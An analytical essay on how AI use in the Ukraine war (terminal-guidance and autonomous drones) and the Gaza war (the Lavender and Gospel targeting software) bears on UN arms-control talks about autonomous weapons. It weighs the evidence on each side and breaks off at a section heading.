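# How AI use in the Ukraine and Gaza wars changed the arms control debate

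## The debate on autonomous weapons before the two wars

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Governments have discussed limits on such weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a United Nations treaty on conventional arms. For the first eight years they had little battlefield evidence. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza provided a good deal, but much of it concerned two related technologies: drones that finish an attack without their pilot, and software that recommends people and buildings to bomb. Whether a treaty would cover either depends on definitions that diplomats were already disputing before the wars.

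### Where the human decision falls

The definition rests on three functions: identifying possible targets, selecting one of them, and engaging, or attacking, it. States disagree on whether the text should include all three. According to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), India, Japan and Singapore want all three because a definition without "identify" might cover ordinary guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom respond that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding the word could narrow the talks too far. Bruun and colleagues interpret this as a dispute about which weapons a future agreement would exclude.

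In a hypothetical strike, an army wants to destroy an enemy truck carrying shells along a road behind the front.

Suppose first that a pilot flying a drone by video link sees the truck, judges it to be a military vehicle and marks it on the screen. Jamming then cuts the link, but onboard software tracks the marked shape and steers the drone into it, which is called terminal guidance. The pilot chose that particular truck at that moment, and the software flew the last stretch.

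Suppose that software sorts through drone footage and intercepted signals and puts a truck on a list of probable ammunition carriers. An officer reads the entry and approves it, and a gun crew fires. The software is a decision-support system, and the officer decides whether to act on its suggestion. Formally, that is a complete human decision, but its value depends on how long the officer looks at the entry and what other information the officer has.

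A commander using an autonomous weapon might send a munition to circle over ten kilometres of road for an hour. Its software holds a "target profile" of a military truck, such as a shape or a heat signature, and the munition dives on the first vehicle that fits. The commander chooses the road, the hour and the profile, but nobody chooses the specific vehicle, so the munition will hit a farmer's truck if that is the first to fit the profile.

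The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, emphasised in its May 2021 position that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) excludes decision-support systems from its scope and says that "locking on" to a pre-defined target does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. Its definition does include some old weapons, such as landmines and the close-in guns that shoot down missiles, so autonomy in this sense is not new and does not require artificial intelligence. According to the ICRC, it has been tolerable because armed forces have mostly aimed such weapons at missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and with an operator watching.

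### The convention and the expert group

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework to which states add protocols, each covering one kind of weapon, such as incendiary weapons, mines or blinding lasers. It had 125 parties in 2021 and has 128 now. They decide by consensus, which in practice gives each a veto.

*Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz, 2026) traces the international debate on autonomous weapons to a 2013 report by Christof Heyns, a UN investigator of unlawful killings, who asked the Human Rights Council to call for national moratoria on developing and deploying them. States preferred to discuss the matter in an arms control forum and moved it to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where talks began in 2014. A Group of Governmental Experts, open to all parties to the convention, has led the work since 2017.

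By 2019 the group had agreed on eleven guiding principles. Two of them are that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that people, rather than machines, remain responsible for their use. This law obliges armies to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. Hardly anyone objects to either principle, but it is harder to agree on what the law requires a person to do. Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems* reports that in 2021 Austria, Brazil and the Red Cross argued that the law calls for value judgements which people cannot hand to a machine. France, Japan, Russia and the United States replied that the law does not explicitly require human involvement, and that delegating some tasks to machines might improve compliance. Most delegations wanted the group to adopt the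 phrase "human control", but others, including Canada, Israel and the United States, refused.

Support nevertheless grew in 2021 for a two-tier approach that would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully and restrict the rest. Governments give up little by accepting the first tier, since existing law already forbids weapons that their users cannot direct at a military target, but they disagree about which weapons belong in it. France and Germany suggested banning "fully" autonomous systems and regulating "partially" autonomous ones. Several delegations doubted that anyone could draw that line, and Bruun describes opinion moving towards rules based on how armies use a weapon.

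The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) offered a more concrete version. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently predict and explain, and any that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the duration, area and scale of use, require a human supervisor able to intervene and switch the weapon off, and restrict targets to those that are military "by nature". An army truck would meet that last test, but a civilian lorry borrowed by an army to carry shells would not. The army's enemy may lawfully attack the lorry, but only its present use makes it a target, and sensors are poor at judging use. The munition over the imagined road could also be used only if there were no civilians on the road. France, the Netherlands and Switzerland were among those who questioned whether such limits on targets were legally feasible.

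### What a limit needs in order to hold

Arms control agreements can fail even when every state signs them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) examined attempts to limit weapons since antiquity to find out why some worked. They found that a weapon's military value mattered most. Armies bought crossbows, for example, even though medieval popes had banned them. Where states do want some restraint, the history suggests that they need four things: a clear definition of what is banned, a way to tell banned items from permitted ones, a way to check compliance, and a reason to keep complying when an enemy may not. Software makes all four harder to achieve.

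States coordinate best around a short and obvious line, such as "no gas." "No AI" is too broad to be one, and Scharre and Lamberth compare it to a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. A rule built on the three functions is narrower, but it still describes what a program does rather than an object anyone can point to. Drafters also guess wrong about young technologies. In 1899 delegates at The Hague banned projectiles filled with poison gas, but in the First World War Germany released gas from canisters instead.

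Banned weapons were easier to tell from permitted ones when the two differed physically. A "smart" bomb can look just like a "dumb" one, and a drone that needs a pilot to mark its target could have exactly the same hardware as one that does not.

Even if inspectors could read the code, the owner can load different software across a whole fleet after they leave, far faster than anyone could build missiles in secret. Inspectors would also learn things useful to an enemy. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) is about limits on training advanced AI models, not about weapons, but the problem it describes is general: fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, which leaves doubt, which leads the other side to demand more access. Scharre and Lamberth suggest regulating what outsiders can see instead. States could prohibit all small armed drones, whatever software they carry. Outsiders could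 check such a rule more easily, but it would also ban drones that people fly by hand, so states would have to give up much more than autonomous weapons.

Scharre and Lamberth argue that in wartime, fear of retaliation in kind restrains armies more than law does. Hitler at first held back from bombing British cities because he expected Britain to do the same to German ones. The threat of retaliation works poorly when cheating can't be detected, or when the technology is so widespread that many states must hold back together. Better inspection would not fully solve this because, as Daley points out, verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where none exists. Scharre and Lamberth also find that an agreement's legal status seems to have had little or no bearing on whether it held. The argument over a treaty versus a voluntary code has so far not eased despite that finding.

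### One ban before use, two after

Both sides cite precedents, and the one treaty advocates like best comes from the CCW itself. In the early 1990s it looked as if armies might soon field lasers that permanently blinded soldiers. In 1995 the parties adopted a protocol against lasers "specifically designed" to do that, and no military has fielded them. The ICRC's lesson from this is that the most successful bans came before the weapon reached the battlefield, when nobody yet had anything to give up.

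Scharre and Lamberth offer a less encouraging explanation, which is that the laser ban is very narrow. Armies kept lasers that temporarily dazzle an enemy, so they gave up little that they wanted. It is hard to think of a comparable exception for autonomous weapons. Armies want weapons that need no radio link because jamming cannot stop them, and any rule that required the link would remove that advantage.

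The ban on landmines, by contrast, was negotiated outside the CCW. The convention had regulated mines in 1980, with rules about marking minefields and keeping them away from towns, but many armies ignored the rules. By the mid-1990s more than 110 million mines lay in 68 countries. When the parties met in 1995 to reconsider, only 14 states supported a ban, and because decisions required consensus, the parties only amended the regulations. Campaigners and sympathetic governments then pursued a ban outside the CCW. Seventy-five states met in Ottawa in October 1996, and the following year 122 signed a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Much the same coalition then sought a ban on cluster munitions, bombs that scatter smaller bomblets, many of which fail to explode on landing and can go off when a civilian picks one up. Ninety-four states signed that ban in 2008, also outside the CCW.

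When states leave a consensus forum to negotiate a treaty, they get a stronger text, but some of the most important military powers don't join. By 2022 the mine treaty had 164 members, and states had removed or destroyed more than 53 million mines. No member of the cluster munitions treaty had used the weapon. But the United States, Russia and China had stayed out of the mine treaty, and Russia used both mines and cluster munitions when it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

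Mines also resemble autonomous weapons more closely than lasers do. The ICRC calls them rudimentary autonomous weapons because the victim sets them off and nobody chooses the victim. The 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines but left anti-vehicle mines legal, and the ICRC now proposes a similar distinction between autonomous weapons that target people and those that target objects.

### December 2021

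The expert group met for 20 days in 2021, more than in any earlier year, to prepare for the CCW's Sixth Review Conference. The parties hold a review conference every five years, and this one could have opened negotiations. The group's Belgian chair proposed a political declaration and a new mandate to work towards an "instrument" on autonomous weapons.

Amnesty International UK's *Geneva*, a press release from the day the conference closed, counted 68 countries that wanted a legal instrument. Bruun's list of supporters includes Austria, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand, Pakistan and China, whose statements Creutz calls vague. The United States promoted a non-binding code of conduct and argued that autonomy could make attacks more accurate. Russia held that existing law was enough and would accept at most a non-binding manual or compendium. Klare (2022), in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic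 Weapons*, says that Russia and the United States both supported the code of conduct. Bruun's account, which separates their positions, is safer because it cites the statements session by session. Australia, France, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and the United Kingdom also warned, to varying degrees, against regulating too early.

The group did not adopt the chair's plan at its last meeting. Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* blamed a small number of states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Russia. Bruun reports that many delegations saw Russia in particular as a significant obstacle. The Review Conference, held from 13 to 17 December, then adopted a compromise. The group would "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", but was not required to negotiate. It would have ten days in 2022 for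 this work, although most delegations had asked for fifteen or twenty.

Sixteen states, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, complained jointly, saying that a government should use its veto "responsibly and seldom". The American delegation replied that disappointment is not the same as failure, an answer Acheson (2021) records with some irritation in *Multilateralism vs. consensus in the quest for a mandate*. Brazil, Chile and Mexico said openly that they would consider a route outside the CCW.

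The advocates mostly lacked a real example, and their argument was about the future. The campaign had sought a treaty before use became common, Amnesty warned that time was running out, and the Palestinian delegation told the conference that governments tend to wait for a disaster before they act. The closest example came from Libya. A UN panel reported in March 2021 that forces there had hunted down retreating convoys a year earlier with remotely flown combat drones or with autonomous weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2, which their users had programmed to attack without a data link. The passage describes what the Kargu-2 could do but does not establish that one of them picked out its own target and killed someone. *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, from the British campaign group Article 36, nevertheless took it as a clear sign that such weapons were coming into use.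 In May 2026 Creutz still considered it unclear whether a fully autonomous weapon had ever killed a person in battle.

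## Ukraine: drones that finish an attack on their own

In most drone strikes in Ukraine, a soldier wearing goggles watches live video from a small drone and flies it, with its explosive, into the target. The video and the steering commands travel by radio. A jammer blocks both by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies, and the drone then usually crashes.

Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, interviewed dozens of officers and manufacturers for *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which the Washington think tank CSIS published in March 2025. She found that Russian units put portable jammers around valuable equipment, each covering 200 to 300 metres, so a drone's link to its pilot tends to fail in the last seconds of an attack. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, and even a working link may delay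 the picture by two or three seconds, long enough for a moving truck to change position.

### Handing over the last kilometre

Terminal guidance gets around this by letting the pilot choose the target before the drone reaches the jammer. With the VGI-9, one of the most widely used Ukrainian systems, the pilot flies towards the front by hand. If jamming starts on the way, a cruise control holds height, speed and direction until the drone leaves the jammed area. The pilot then finds a target on the screen and locks on to it, and the software flies the remaining distance, usually 100 to 1,000 metres. In a similar module from the company The Fourth Law, one algorithm tracks the target's movement, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline.

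A VGI-9 pilot can still adjust the drone's course towards a weak point in the armour while the link works. If the link fails, the drone carries on towards the truck, which a person has still chosen, but nobody can call off the attack if a civilian car pulls up alongside.

Instead of relying on software to overcome jamming, a drone can trail a fibre-optic cable, which gives the enemy no signal to jam and keeps the pilot in control until impact. According to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026), cable drones now make up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. But the cable's weight reduces the amount of explosive a drone can carry and shortens its flight. Cable is also no use for the Ukrainian drones that now attack Russian supply lines more than 100 kilometres behind the front.

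### How many drones per hit

CSIS puts the success rate of ordinary strike drones at 10 to 20 per cent, and of drones with autonomous navigation at 70 to 80 per cent. If attempts are independent, a hit takes an average of 5 to 10 drones without autonomous navigation and about 1.3 to 1.4 with it. A unit that wanted a 90 per cent chance of at least one hit would need 15 drones at a 15 per cent success rate, and 2 at 75 per cent.

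These percentages come from interviews in which people from several military organisations and companies agreed that they were right. That is weaker evidence than a trial in which the same pilots flew the same missions with and without the software. The gain also depends on the pilot's skill. Operators told Bondar that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time, so they already need only two or three drones per hit, and the software roughly halves that number. Ordinary pilots gain far more, and they can learn to use the software in a day or less. "Hit" is also used fairly loosely here, since the drone will probably strike the tank but not necessarily where the armour is thin.

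Some products seem to have done worse. The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026) reports that manufacturers rushed AI targeting systems to the front and that not all worked. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, wants standard benchmarks for battlefield performance, which suggests buyers still lack a reliable way to compare hit rates.

It is also hard to say how common the technology is. Ukraine contracted nearly 2 million drones in 2024, of which only about 10,000 definitely had AI guidance. Bondar estimated in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) that the army wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. By August 2026 Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, counted more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems in use at the front,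 but this is a count of products, which could be installed on many drones or few. Thomas's *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (2026) reports a claim by Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, that drones account for 95 per cent of battlefield strikes, but that figure includes drones that people fly all the way to the target.

### The Russian side

Russia has put terminal guidance on some of its cheapest weapons. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes the Molniya, a foam and plywood aircraft that volunteers first built in garages for about $300. Once the operator has locked on, the software follows a moving shape that stands out from the background. It does not classify the target, so it would follow a bus as readily as a tank. All the mass-produced versions have this feature. In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched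 about 2,200 Molniya-2s, compared with about 400 Lancets, an older attack drone that costs around $50,000.

It is less clear how much the Lancet does by itself. One operator described a feature called "Ira" that takes over in the final approach. But Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of a strike that the manufacturer had publicised, on a Ukrainian naval drone, thought a person had probably steered the Lancet all the way to the target.

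Russia's V2U drone may go well beyond terminal guidance. Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that it could search for and select targets by itself. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) dates its first known use to February 2025. It also reports a May attack on the village of Velykyi Burluk, as described by Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist who inspects recovered drones. Seven V2Us apparently detected vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market, formed a circle and dived. Bondar treats this attack as evidence of autonomous target selection and concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon.

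The attack on the village is weaker evidence of autonomy than it looks, because a person may have chosen the market in May. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 still carried mobile-phone modems, through which a pilot could fly them. The drones recovered in October and November are stronger evidence, because they had no modem or other means of communication. Nobody could have chosen their targets during the flight, although someone could have loaded a fixed location before launch. All of this evidence comes from one side in the war, and it would be good for an independent laboratory to take one of these drones apart. Still, a drone with a camera, an Nvidia computer, object-recognition software and no radio is better physical evidence of an autonomous weapon than anything published about Libya.

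If the V2Us did choose the market, Long War Journal suggests, their software may have failed to distinguish civilian from military targets, or its makers may have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because soldiers often drive them. Better image recognition would help with the first problem but not the second.

### "Terminator mode"

On 10 June 2026 *New Scientist* reported what may be the first deliberate use of autonomous drones to kill people. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, who was speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. He said that in a one-off test about two years earlier, ten quadcopters flew to an area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar and switched to what he called "Terminator mode". Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying that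 the drones had no connection and sent no video, and that "everything it sees will be killed". Piloted drones sent to look afterwards found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

If this is accurate, the quadcopters were autonomous weapons under any definition states are debating, and their targets included people. Kokhanovskyy described no way for the software to spare a wounded soldier or one trying to surrender. The Red Cross proposal would ban such a weapon outright.

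The only evidence for the test is Kokhanovskyy's account, which Kyiv has not confirmed. He sells drones and had a reason to advertise what they can do, particularly as officials at the same event said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. But he was also admitting to something that Ukraine officially does not do. There was no video link, so there may be no recording, and finding bodies afterwards in a heavily contested area does not establish what killed them.

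Retellings have made the story sound more certain than it is. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) turns "a couple" into two soldiers and says that the manufacturer "confirmed" the deaths. SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) places the test during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, but Russia was on the offensive around Chasiv Yar in mid-2024. Either the date or the setting is probably wrong.

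An independent panel wrote the UN report on Libya, but it did not connect any death to a target that software had chosen. Kokhanovskyy is an interested party, but he describes a particular mission, a deliberate decision to cut the link, and bodies. His account is better evidence that an autonomous weapon has killed someone, though it falls short of proof.

Ukrainian officers describe their normal practice differently. One commander told *New Scientist* that his unit uses only semi-autonomous tools and that a human picks the target, according to a summary by AI Directory. CSIS heard much the same in its interviews. These statements don't rule out a single experiment, but they suggest it was not typical. Still, it is too strong to say that a human is always in the loop. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* describes a Ukrainian interceptor called Octopus, built to destroy incoming drones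 without a person approving each interception. It attacks machines in the air, and armies have long accepted this kind of autonomy in missile defence.

Tom's Hardware describes a Ukrainian ban on fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack. But in 2025 CSIS found that Ukraine had no legal or policy definition of an autonomous weapon, so what the ban covers depends largely on who interprets it.

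### Are rules already too late?

Treaty advocates argue that the war shows these weapons have arrived before the rules for them. *The Machines Aren't Waiting*, by Project Ploughshares, a Canadian member of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, opens with Operation Spiderweb, in which 117 Ukrainian drones attacked Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025. It highlights the drones' terminal guidance and says that autonomy is "no longer speculative". But it also says that humans chose the targets. The Red Cross proposal would not restrict terminal guidance for targets that humans chose, so the V2U would have been a better example.

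A more persuasive version of the argument is about where terminal guidance leads. The Fourth Law told CSIS that terminal guidance was the first of five steps towards full autonomy, and that the third was software that finds targets by itself. In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) worries that battlefield incentives will push humans out of targeting completely. Some Ukrainian officials have given her reason to worry. Fedorov has said, "We strive for full autonomy." Kyrylo Budanov, head of the president's office, said in April 2026 that Ukraine needs drones that identify targets independently and already has some in development, according to *Ukrainian official advocates for artificial intelligence, autonomous drones for battlefield deployment* (Hollingworth, 2026). Tsvok was more cautious that month, telling the Associated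 Press that the aim was efficiency and not "100% autonomy".

Advocates also ask who would answer for a war crime. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, told UN News (2025) that it might be the manufacturer or the programmer, and that nobody could easily say which. The war complicates this argument, because human control has not protected civilians from pilots who want to hit them. Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge, writes in the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) that Russian pilots have deliberately attacked civilians with cable drones, which they control until impact. Short-range drones killed 577 civilians in 2025 and injured 3,288. Mako uses the cable-drone attacks to rebut Russia's claim that autonomy improves compliance with the law, but they are a poor test of that claim because a person flies the drone. The attacks do show that a rule requiring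 human control would have to work alongside prosecuting the people who misuse it.

### Survival, software and missing logs

Treaty sceptics can reply that a country fighting for its existence will not give up a weapon that works. Tsvok said that AI is "about our survival" in an interview carried by Newsday (2026), though he did not mention a treaty. The shortage of soldiers is stronger evidence for the sceptics' argument than his remark. Fedorov disclosed that 200,000 troops were absent without leave, and The Cipher Brief reports that front-line units are at 50 to 60 per cent of full strength. One brigade lost up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a week.

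This is a good argument against any rule that requires a working radio link, but a weaker one against the narrower rules that have been proposed. The large gain in hit rates comes from drones whose targets a person has chosen, and Octopus attacks other drones. Ukraine could keep both under the Red Cross proposal. It would have to give up software that searches for people and attacks them. So far, the only public evidence that such software has helped Ukraine is attacks on a couple of soldiers and a truck, though Budanov evidently expects more from it.

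The second objection is that a software update could turn a permitted drone into a banned one. Mako notes in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that military institutions write rules for equipment that stays the same, while software can change what that equipment can do a week later. Ukraine already has an example in the ZIR kit, which is about the size of a bar of soap and detects infantry, trucks, tanks and civilian cars from a kilometre away. Its maker is working towards a version that flies, finds and attacks targets without help.

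Mako also points out that a drone without a link may leave no video or operator's log, so investigators could struggle to establish whether an attack was lawful, and the army responsible could more easily deny it. Captured drones help a little. Ukrainian analysts learned a good deal about the V2U by opening it up, including that its later versions had no modem, but they could not learn from the parts why a particular drone dived at a particular car. Ukraine encrypts its own guidance software so that Russia cannot study it. The Cipher Brief recommends thorough logging and a written record of what commanders ask a system to do. An army could make that written record before launch, when no jammer can interfere, but outsiders would still have to trust the army to show it to them.

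### What the landmine withdrawals prove

The treaty banning anti-personnel mines is a recent test of whether countries that feel threatened will keep to a ban. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving it, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined. All five had left by the end of February 2026. Ukraine, also a member, announced that it was suspending its obligations.

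For the sceptics, this is a strong precedent. None of the five governments was at war, so fear of an invasion was enough to make them want the banned mines back. The treaty was narrow and had always let them keep anti-vehicle mines, but that did not change their decision.

But the precedent does not show that such a treaty is worthless. More than 150 states stayed in, including Norway, which also borders Russia. The five that left had gone without these mines for years, and they withdrew openly, with six months' notice, so neighbours and enemies could see what they were doing. Mines are also unusually useful to a small army with a long land border, and it is not yet clear that software for hunting people is as useful. However, a treaty on autonomous weapons would be easier to break secretly. A government that wants to lay a minefield has to make, store and bury the mines, whereas one that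 wanted autonomous drones could stay in the treaty and quietly change the software.

Mako would give up on a total ban, which adversaries might ignore, and seek international standards for testing, evaluation and accountability. Alexander Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute thinks that framing the choice as a treaty or nothing is part of the problem. He calls this the "ban or bust" mentality in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*. His research with a colleague found that policymakers privately weigh many more options, which differ in how restrictive a rule should be, which harms it should cover, and whether to build it all at once or in steps. A political declaration or guidance on existing law could influence armies now and prepare the ground for a treaty later.

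Blanchard uses the war to argue for urgency, but his claim that autonomous weapons are causing daily casualties in Ukraine goes further than the evidence. His main argument does not depend on that claim. Terminal guidance, interceptors and drones that hunt people raise different problems, and governments could agree on one without settling the others. Some states in the global South want binding rules because, they argue, voluntary principles rarely restrain the powerful. Blanchard acknowledges that a franker discussion might reveal more agreement than diplomats expect, or too many disagreements to settle.

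## Gaza: software that proposed whom and what to bomb

In Gaza, Israeli intelligence officers used software to draw up lists of people and buildings, which the air force then bombed. Most of what the public knows about this software comes from +972 Magazine, which is run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, and its Hebrew sister site Local Call. On 3 April 2024 the two published an investigation by Yuval Abraham. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) drew on accounts from six intelligence officers who had served in the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and had first-hand experience of such software.

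### From a rating to a bomb

In earlier wars the army kept a short list of "human targets", senior commanders whom it was prepared to bomb at home with their families present. Before each strike an officer had to confirm that the man was a commander and find out where he lived, how he communicated and when he was at home. After 7 October the army extended the category to every member of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, whatever their rank. Officers could not do this work by hand for tens of thousands of people, most of whom Israel had not been tracking.

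A program called Lavender proposed whom to target. The officers told +972 Magazine that it analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The ratings were based on how closely people resembled known operatives. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine and gives examples of what might raise a rating, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. Officers chose the rating above which a person became a potential target. At its peak, the list of potential targets had about 37,000 names.

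About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind them. For a junior suspect, the only check was whether the target was a man, because the military wings have no women. A senior officer, "B.", spent about 20 seconds on each name, did dozens a day and felt he had "zero added value as a human". His check would catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife but miss one given to a son or brother, which B. said was the most common mistake.

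The names then went into tracking programs. One, which the army called "Where's Daddy?", alerted an officer when a marked man entered his family's home. One officer said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Before a strike, officers compared the number of civilians likely to die with a preset limit, which two sources put at 15 or 20 for a junior militant. The army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths for some senior commanders. Sometimes nobody checked again before the strike that the man was still home, and the bomb fell after he had left.

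A different program, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), proposed buildings, including the homes of suspected militants. The army has been more open about this one. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, from November 2023, quotes an army statement that the Gospel helps "produce targets at a fast pace". It also quotes Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, as saying that an AI-based targeting unit had produced 100 targets a day in 2021, whereas the army had once found 50 a year in Gaza. Israel struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or about 430 a day. In the 2014 war it struck between 100 and 120 a day, and former officers recalled running out of worthwhile targets after three weeks.

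### Working through the numbers

If 10 per cent of the 37,000 names were wrong, 3,700 people were listed by mistake. Checking the whole list would take about 206 hours of work at 20 seconds a name, or about 6,170 hours at ten minutes a name. Twenty officers working twelve-hour days would finish in less than a day at the faster rate and in just under 26 days at the slower one.

The army's targeting division includes hundreds of officers and soldiers. Two hundred of them could have spent ten minutes on every name by working about 31 hours each, so a lack of staff does not explain very well why each name got 20 seconds. It does explain why the army dropped the old procedure, since the same 200 people would have needed about six months if building a proper case took one person a full working day.

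None of this shows how many people were killed by mistake. The army did not attack everyone on the list, and nobody has published how many it did attack. The length of the list also depended on the threshold. B. said that officers lowered it when targets ran short, and that at times the program began to return police and civil defence workers. The error rate was probably above 10 per cent on those days. The army checked the program's accuracy by testing a sample for affiliation with Hamas, which governed Gaza and employed many people who did not fight, so the check could count a civilian as a correct identification.

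The error rate also leaves out most of the dead. Suppose the air force bombs 100 homes, killing everyone inside, and each home contains a marked man and ten relatives, a household size that one of the officers used as an example. Ten of the marked men and all 1,000 relatives are civilians. A flawless list would have spared those ten men and their 100 relatives, assuming the army did not bomb ten other homes instead. The other 900 civilians would still have died in strikes on correctly identified militants.

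### The army's answer

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) replied at length to the Guardian, which had received the officers' accounts from +972. The IDF said that it uses no AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", not a list of people officers may attack. It said that analysts must verify each target independently, and that commanders assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm of each strike and do not proceed if the harm would be excessive. It added that the legality of that decision depends on what commanders knew before the strike, not on its result.

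In its reply, the IDF also defended the bombing. Members of an armed group's military wing are lawful targets, and the IDF said its policy on targeting them had not changed during the war. It accused Hamas of placing fighters and weapons in homes, hospitals and schools. It said a "clear majority" of its munitions were guided, and that aircraft computers calculate a precise release point for the rest. It also said it investigates exceptional incidents and "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

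Much of this could be true even if the officers' accounts are accurate. Written directives can require a check that officers skip when they are busy, and a database becomes a kill list once commanders tell officers to treat it as one. The figures on bombs don't quite conflict either. CNN reported a US intelligence estimate that about 45 per cent were unguided, which would mean a small majority were guided. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the IDF does not appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale.

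The denial that any system predicts who is a militant is harder to accept. +972 obtained footage of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre. He described a program that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said that his unit ranked the results and set a threshold. The army had used the program in Gaza in May 2021. He also insisted that people make the final decision.

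### What came out later

The accounts of six anonymous officers are weak evidence for claims about a whole army, and the officers did not agree on everything. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. Others said that permission to rely on Lavender's lists came about two weeks into the war. If both are right, the army can't have bombed many people on the basis of a rating and a 20-second check. But Abraham, in The New Yorker's *Inside Israel’s Bombing Campaign in Gaza* (2024), describes the practice as extremely prevalent in the first two months. He also says that some lower-ranking officers found the minimal check outrageous and looked further before approving a name. Israel's military censor had to vet his article, but its approval does not confirm that the story is true.

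The limits on civilian deaths have the best support. In the New York Times, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) draws on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. It reports that at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, the military leadership issued an order that let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 people in each strike. That matches the higher of the two figures that +972's sources gave. Officers could still have weighed each strike individually under such a limit, as the IDF says they must, but +972's sources said nobody did this for strikes on junior militants.

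Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four tools, including Lavender, the Gospel and "Where's Daddy?", and found that they used faulty data and inexact approximations. It warned that relying on them could lead Israeli forces to break the law on distinguishing military targets from civilians. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, concluded that the army had used AI more for speed than for accuracy. It added that nobody could fully check reports about the systems without access to them, which is still true.

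More testimony came in September 2026 with the documentary *‘NAZA’*, named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Abraham and Szor (2026) interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, over three years. One knew of hundreds of cases in which he cleared a strike while a family was going about its life, with a television on or a baby crying. Twenty-four witnesses are better than six, but Abraham had already published some of their testimony in +972 and elsewhere, so the film partly repeats earlier evidence.

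The IDF answered that nobody could verify who the witnesses were, or even whether they had served in the army. In a longer rebuttal on 1 October, it denied letting AI select targets, approving strikes that risked 500 civilian deaths, or ignoring the outcomes of strikes, according to Ben Kimon (2026) in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*. *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (i24NEWS, 2026) reports the army's complaint that "junior intelligence personnel" had mischaracterised the process, which comes close to conceding that they did serve. Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, also doubts that the witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe, and says that the army designed the system to minimise casualties. The complaint about anonymity is fair, but Abraham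 says his sources would go to prison if he exposed them. The army presumably has records of who approved what and how quickly, and could publish some of them.

### Why a treaty on autonomous weapons would miss Lavender

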